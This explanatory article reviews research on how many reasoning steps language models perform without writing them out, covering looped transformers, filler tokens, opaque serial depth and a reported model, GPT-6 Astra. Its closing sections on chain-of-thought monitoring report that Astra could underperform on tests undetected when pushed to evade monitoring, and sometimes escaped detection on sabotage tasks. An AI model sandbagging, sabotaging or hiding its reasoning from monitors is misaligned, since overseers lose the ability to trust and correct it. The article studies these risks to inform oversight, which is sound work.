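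*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written steps in three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the models got 14–40% right when answering directly and 74–94% when writing out their steps. On two multiple-choice tests that depend mostly on recall, writing out steps added less than five percentage points. Within the benchmarks, direct accuracy fell as problems required more steps in sequence, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level. A depth limit would produce this pattern, but the mathematics problems also require arithmetic, so the results are only indirect evidence about lookup. The direct answers could also be up to 32 tokens long, or 64 on the harder mathematics test, which left room for a few extra passes through the model.

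Each token a model writes carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, although later passes can also read the vectors stored at earlier positions. This limit doesn't hinder a model following an assignment chain, because the next hop needs only a variable's name.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets more serial steps without generating intermediate tokens by running a block of layers repeatedly, feeding the output vectors of each pass into the next. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives Nanbeige4.2-3B as a simple example. It runs its 22 layers twice, so it has the serial depth of a 44-layer model and needs about as much computation, but stores the weights of only 22.

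With looping, training also doesn't have to produce separate heads for later hops, because the heads that perform the first hop run again in the next loop. Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that each loop can simulate one written step. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saunshi's team also found that L layers looped T times nearly match a model with L × T separate layers on reasoning tasks.

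Sesodia and colleagues tested looping on pointer following. The prompt lists every link of a single 16-node cycle in random order and asks which node is a given number of hops, from 1 to 15, from a starting node. Every node is a possible answer, so a blind guess is right 6% of the time. For more than eight hops, going backwards around the cycle is shorter, so no question needs more than eight steps. The table shows how many of five training runs learned all 15 hop counts.

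| Layers in the block | Times run | Total depth | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | at least 4 |

No model with a total depth of eight or less learned the task. At one hop per layer, eight hops take nine layers, so those models may have been too shallow, although they may also have been harder to train. Among the deeper models, total depth mattered less than how many times the layers repeated. The ordinary 32-layer model failed every time, despite having eight times as many parameters as the model that ran four layers eight times.

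But the ordinary model could also represent a solution. With a learning rate about a third as high, it succeeded in four of five runs, while the looped model still succeeded in all five. Looping therefore seems mainly to have made a solution easier to find in training. Long chains remained hard for both models. On cycles of 32 nodes, where going backwards doesn't help, the looped model learned six hops in one run and at most one hop in the other two, and the ordinary model never learned more than one.

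Sesodia and colleagues then trained linear probes on the vector just before the answer to read each node along the route. On eight-hop questions, most looped models made about one hop per loop if they had enough loops. A model with 16 loops of two layers finished the route by loop 12. A model with only four loops of eight layers made several hops in a single loop.

In the ordinary 32-layer model that had learned at the lower rate, the probes found nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers on four-hop questions, then found all four later nodes between layers 26 and 30. The model seems to have made about one hop per layer near the top of the network, while the looped models took two to four layers per hop. The advantage of looping in these experiments therefore did not come from using fewer layers per hop.

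To test whether the model uses the information the probes read, Sesodia and colleagues replaced the vectors at the end of the prompt with those from a second prompt that had the same links but a different starting node. The model always gave the second prompt's answer from the second loop onward in two of three runs, and from the sixth loop onward in the third. The copied vectors therefore determine the answer, but they don't necessarily hold the current node, because vectors that held the starting node or the finished answer could have the same effect.

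A better test uses a second prompt with different links. If a vector holds only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the original prompt's links. Only one of five runs did this, so the evidence that each loop moves one hop from the current node is still incomplete. Evidence from larger models is weaker. Sesodia and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found little sign of one step per loop in Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model, though Lu and colleagues did not train probes.

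### Looping in language models

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared ordinary and looped language models trained on about 400 billion tokens of general text. One set of tests, called reasoning primitives, combines word-copying tasks with assignment problems such as a=3,b=8,c=a,d=b,c=?. Another set measures recall of facts that are not in the prompt.

| Model | Separate layers | Layers run | Reasoning primitives | Recall score |
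|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 16.6% | 10.4 |
| Looped | 4 | 24 | 33.8% | 15.1 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 35.4% | 17.3 |
| Looped | 12 | 24 | 41.2% | 15.3 |
| Looped in the middle only | 12 | 24 | 39.9% | 17.0 |
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 34.6% | 18.6 |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 48.0% | 19.1 |

Increasing an ordinary model from 12 to 24 separate layers did not improve its score on the reasoning primitives, but running the same 12 layers twice added about six points. Kapl and colleagues got the best score without looping, by "growing" a model from a shallow network. They repeatedly duplicated its middle layers, making copies whose weights could then change independently. Both gains may come from having several layers that can do the same job, whether or not they share weights. The scores average copying and assignment, so they don't show how much of each gain came from lookup.

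Another experiment tested one-hop and two-hop assignments, written as code, separately. Before fine-tuning, most models scored near chance on both. With 64 training examples, the grown model and the one looped in the middle rose above chance, while the ordinary 24-layer model was still near chance with 128. On two-hop problems, the model looped in the middle did best with larger training sets. These models all ran 24 layers, far more than one or two hops need, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the ordinary model's failure.

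### Looking up stored facts more than once

Looping may help even more when the facts are in the model's weights. In the "Imagine" question from earlier, an ordinary model's layers that store the second fact may come too early to make use of the first. *DiscoLoop* (2026) explains that a looped model can search the same stored facts again in its next loop.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 invented facts. The models learned every fact individually, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question during training. Ordinary four-layer and eight-layer models never learned to combine these facts. A model that ran four layers twice learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the data, and running the layers four times reduced this to about 2,000.

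The eight-layer model has the same depth as four layers run twice, so depth alone can't explain the difference. The logit lens showed that the eight-layer model found the intermediate item even for these unfamiliar combinations but failed at the second lookup. Balesni and colleagues saw a similar failure in Llama 3 8B.

Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer questions about a smaller set of facts, adding one hop at a time. With eight loops of four layers, a model learned questions of up to 16 hops, or two layers per hop. Running more loops than in training let it answer questions of up to 24 hops. Too many loops stopped this from working, because the model's preference for the right answer peaked and then weakened. The right number of loops therefore depends on the question.

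### Filler tokens add room but no layers

Filler tokens are meaningless text placed after a question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Greenblatt added them to the multi-hop questions described earlier, which are about known facts. One three-hop question asks on what day of the month the winner of a Nobel Prize in Literature was born, with the year of the prize given as 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum.

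| Model | Hops | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

The model processes the filler in parallel with the rest of the prompt, so the filler doesn't change the number of sequential attention steps between the question and the answer.

Filler tokens add positions after the question that can work on it. Several positions could retrieve the same fact, or explore different candidates, before the last position combines the results. This could help even when a question requires hops in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro could answer some three-hop questions without filler, so it must have had enough layers for two hops. Its failures on two-hop questions were probably due to unreliable retrieval, which extra positions could improve. Filler did not raise the limit on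 hops, since scores on four-hop questions stayed at or near chance.

Greenblatt also asked models to add up the answers to several one-hop questions. Models can look up these answers in parallel, and they did better on the sums than on chains with the same number of lookups. This is consistent with a limit on serial steps, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. Filler also helped with the sums.

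Repeating the question worked about as well as filler. The causal mask gives another reason for this, because the model can attend to the whole question as it processes each word of the second copy. The same applies to Claude Opus 4.5's scores on lookup tables, since that prompt repeated both the question and the tables. The second copy of a table comes after the question, so the model can use the positions in that copy to look for relevant entries.

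The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain. Users can't turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of each answer and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning may still have gone undetected.

### What GPT-6 Astra can do without writing

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Earlier that week, according to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. OpenAI did not confirm the report, but Raschka considers it highly likely to be true.

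Subramani compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written questions, most of which the models had to answer from facts in their weights. To answer one of them, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade named its airport after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with the last capital city down the Danube, then the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and finally Ulm with Einstein's birthplace. Each of these links counts as one step in the table.

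| The question starts from | Steps | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Adding Einstein's birthplace as a hop cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. His birthplace is well known, so a shortage of serial steps is a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge. The percentages come from asking each version of this one question 20 or 50 times, so they don't measure Astra's accuracy on six-step questions in general. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any answer.

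*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives results from 37 benchmarks in the Think Fast suite, which tests models without written reasoning. One benchmark has 1,000 lookup questions of up to ten hops. Astra answered all of them correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. The post doesn't include the prompts, but a lookup test probably supplies the facts in the prompt. If so, Astra's ten hops are well beyond the roughly four that DeepSeek-V4-Flash managed on assignment programs. The comparison is rough because distractors and the order of the lines can make a chain easier or harder.

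Astra's lookup score was already perfect without filler tokens, but adding 500 of them raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. So even a model that can follow unusually long chains can benefit from more parallel computation.

### Looping, better training or familiar questions

Astra's advantage could come from looping, greater general capability, or having seen the test questions in training (contamination). Contamination is the least convincing explanation for the multi-hop results. Subramani suspected it when Astra did unexpectedly well on competition mathematics, but thought it much less likely after writing new questions and seeing the same advantage. Contamination is harder to rule out for the Think Fast results because they use existing benchmarks.

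General capability is the better-supported explanation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was natural for more capable models to reveal less of their reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data, and thinks looping may have helped a little. Jin and colleagues showed that training can matter this much with a small add-on that let Qwen3-8B follow 24-hop chains without extra layers. Models had also become much better at Greenblatt's multi-hop questions before Astra.

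Subramani objects that "greater capability" does not explain how a model fits more lookups into a forward pass. Looping would explain it, because the model could search its stored facts again on each loop and pass whole vectors, rather than single tokens, to the next.

Raschka quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which limits how much extra depth could be involved. This doesn't rule out looping, though some people have treated it as evidence against it. If each hop took a fixed number of layers, going from two or three hops to four or five would require about twice the depth. The statement allows for such an increase because it compares Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol.

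Extra depth can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 rarely managed two hops from memory, so doubling its depth without improving how it used its layers would probably not have produced Astra's results. Looping could still be important even if Astra is no deeper than Sol. Kohli and colleagues found that looped models could combine facts that an ordinary model of the same depth could not, and Sesodia and colleagues found that looped models also did better at equal depth when the facts were in the prompt.

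A direct test would be to train two models of the same total depth on the same data, one looped and one ordinary, and compare them on both kinds of question. Kapl and colleagues ran a similar comparison with much smaller models, but only OpenAI could do it for Astra. The published tests of Astra compare it with models that differ in many other ways, so they can't separate the effect of looping from the effect of training.

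### Thousands of possible steps, a few observed hops

A layer is an awkward unit of depth because the amount of work done in one can vary between designs. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind instead count elementary operations. They treat a neural network as a circuit in which each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding 1,000 numbers takes ten steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

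Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit from one readable token to the next. Strictly, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of four Gemma 3 models from the models' actual designs. T is the number of tokens.

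| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

By the same formula, filler tokens add little depth. For a 100-token question, adding 300 filler tokens to Gemma 3 27B's prompt raises the bound by 40 steps, or about 0.3%. The increase comes only from adding up more numbers within an attention layer, and the filler tokens don't let the model perform an additional lookup after that layer.

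Jin and colleagues found that the same size of Gemma 3 reliably followed chains of assignments for only 3.6 hops. The bound of 11,662 serial steps works out to about 190 for each of the model's 62 layers. Most of those steps are routine arithmetic, such as multiplying and adding up long vectors, so the result does not mean that each hop uses more than 3,000 steps. A hop needs at least one layer's attention. At one layer per hop, the model could follow 61 hops, 17 times as many as it actually followed.

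The gap between 3.6 and 61 hops has more to do with training than with depth. Training on ordinary text rarely rewards a model for following long chains without writing out the steps, and not every layer learns to do lookups. Opaque serial depth is therefore useful for comparing how much unseen sequential computation different designs allow, but it does not predict how much a particular model performs. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra's depth is similar in scale to GPT-4's, even though Astra can follow much longer chains.

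The measure is more informative about designs that remove written steps altogether. Running a block of layers R times multiplies that block's contribution to the depth by R. Some experimental models feed their final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If people can't read those vectors, the depth adds up over the whole series of passes, and the number of layers sets no fixed limit on it.

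### Does hard reasoning have to be written down?

Developers monitor a model's chain of thought partly because they expect it to contain the reasoning behind difficult actions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical basis for this expectation. An ordinary transformer can pass results from its top layers back to its bottom layers only through written tokens, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text. Some problems probably require such a series. Planning in an uncertain environment is one of them if widely believed conjectures hold, because no shallow circuit could then solve it in general.

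This supports the claim that reasoning must be written down if it needs more sequential steps than one forward pass can perform. A problem can be hard for people without needing that many steps. On the Think Fast competition mathematics problems, Astra scored 77% without written steps, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed to solve such problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning, as Semafor reported in *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

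The post on Think Fast estimates that Astra can answer half of the questions that take people a given time, most likely 15 to 40 minutes but possibly as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The comparable figure for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. The estimate for Astra depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that it would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. Without those benchmarks, the same calculation gives two and a half hours. Time is also a poor guide to serial depth, because a person may spend half an hour checking possibilities that a model can consider in parallel.

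Training also changes how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Most pretrained models tested on assignment programs needed to write after two to four hops, so their text would be a fairly good record of any long chain. With Jin and colleagues' add-on, a model could follow much longer chains without writing, although its layers stayed the same. A developer therefore can't tell from the design alone what a model has to write down, and would need to test each new version.

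Even when a model has to pass intermediate results through its tokens, the text may not reveal what a monitor is looking for. The theory does not guarantee that the model explains those results clearly or mentions its purpose. Deliberately doing badly on a test may need very few steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It could also sometimes avoid detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in coded form inside ordinary text.

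These results don't show that looping made Astra harder to monitor. Raschka notes that the decline mostly accompanied shorter and less informative reasoning, which could result from a more capable model needing fewer written steps. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI says Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI may also need to monitor models' internal activations, or find ways to make them write down more of their reasoning.
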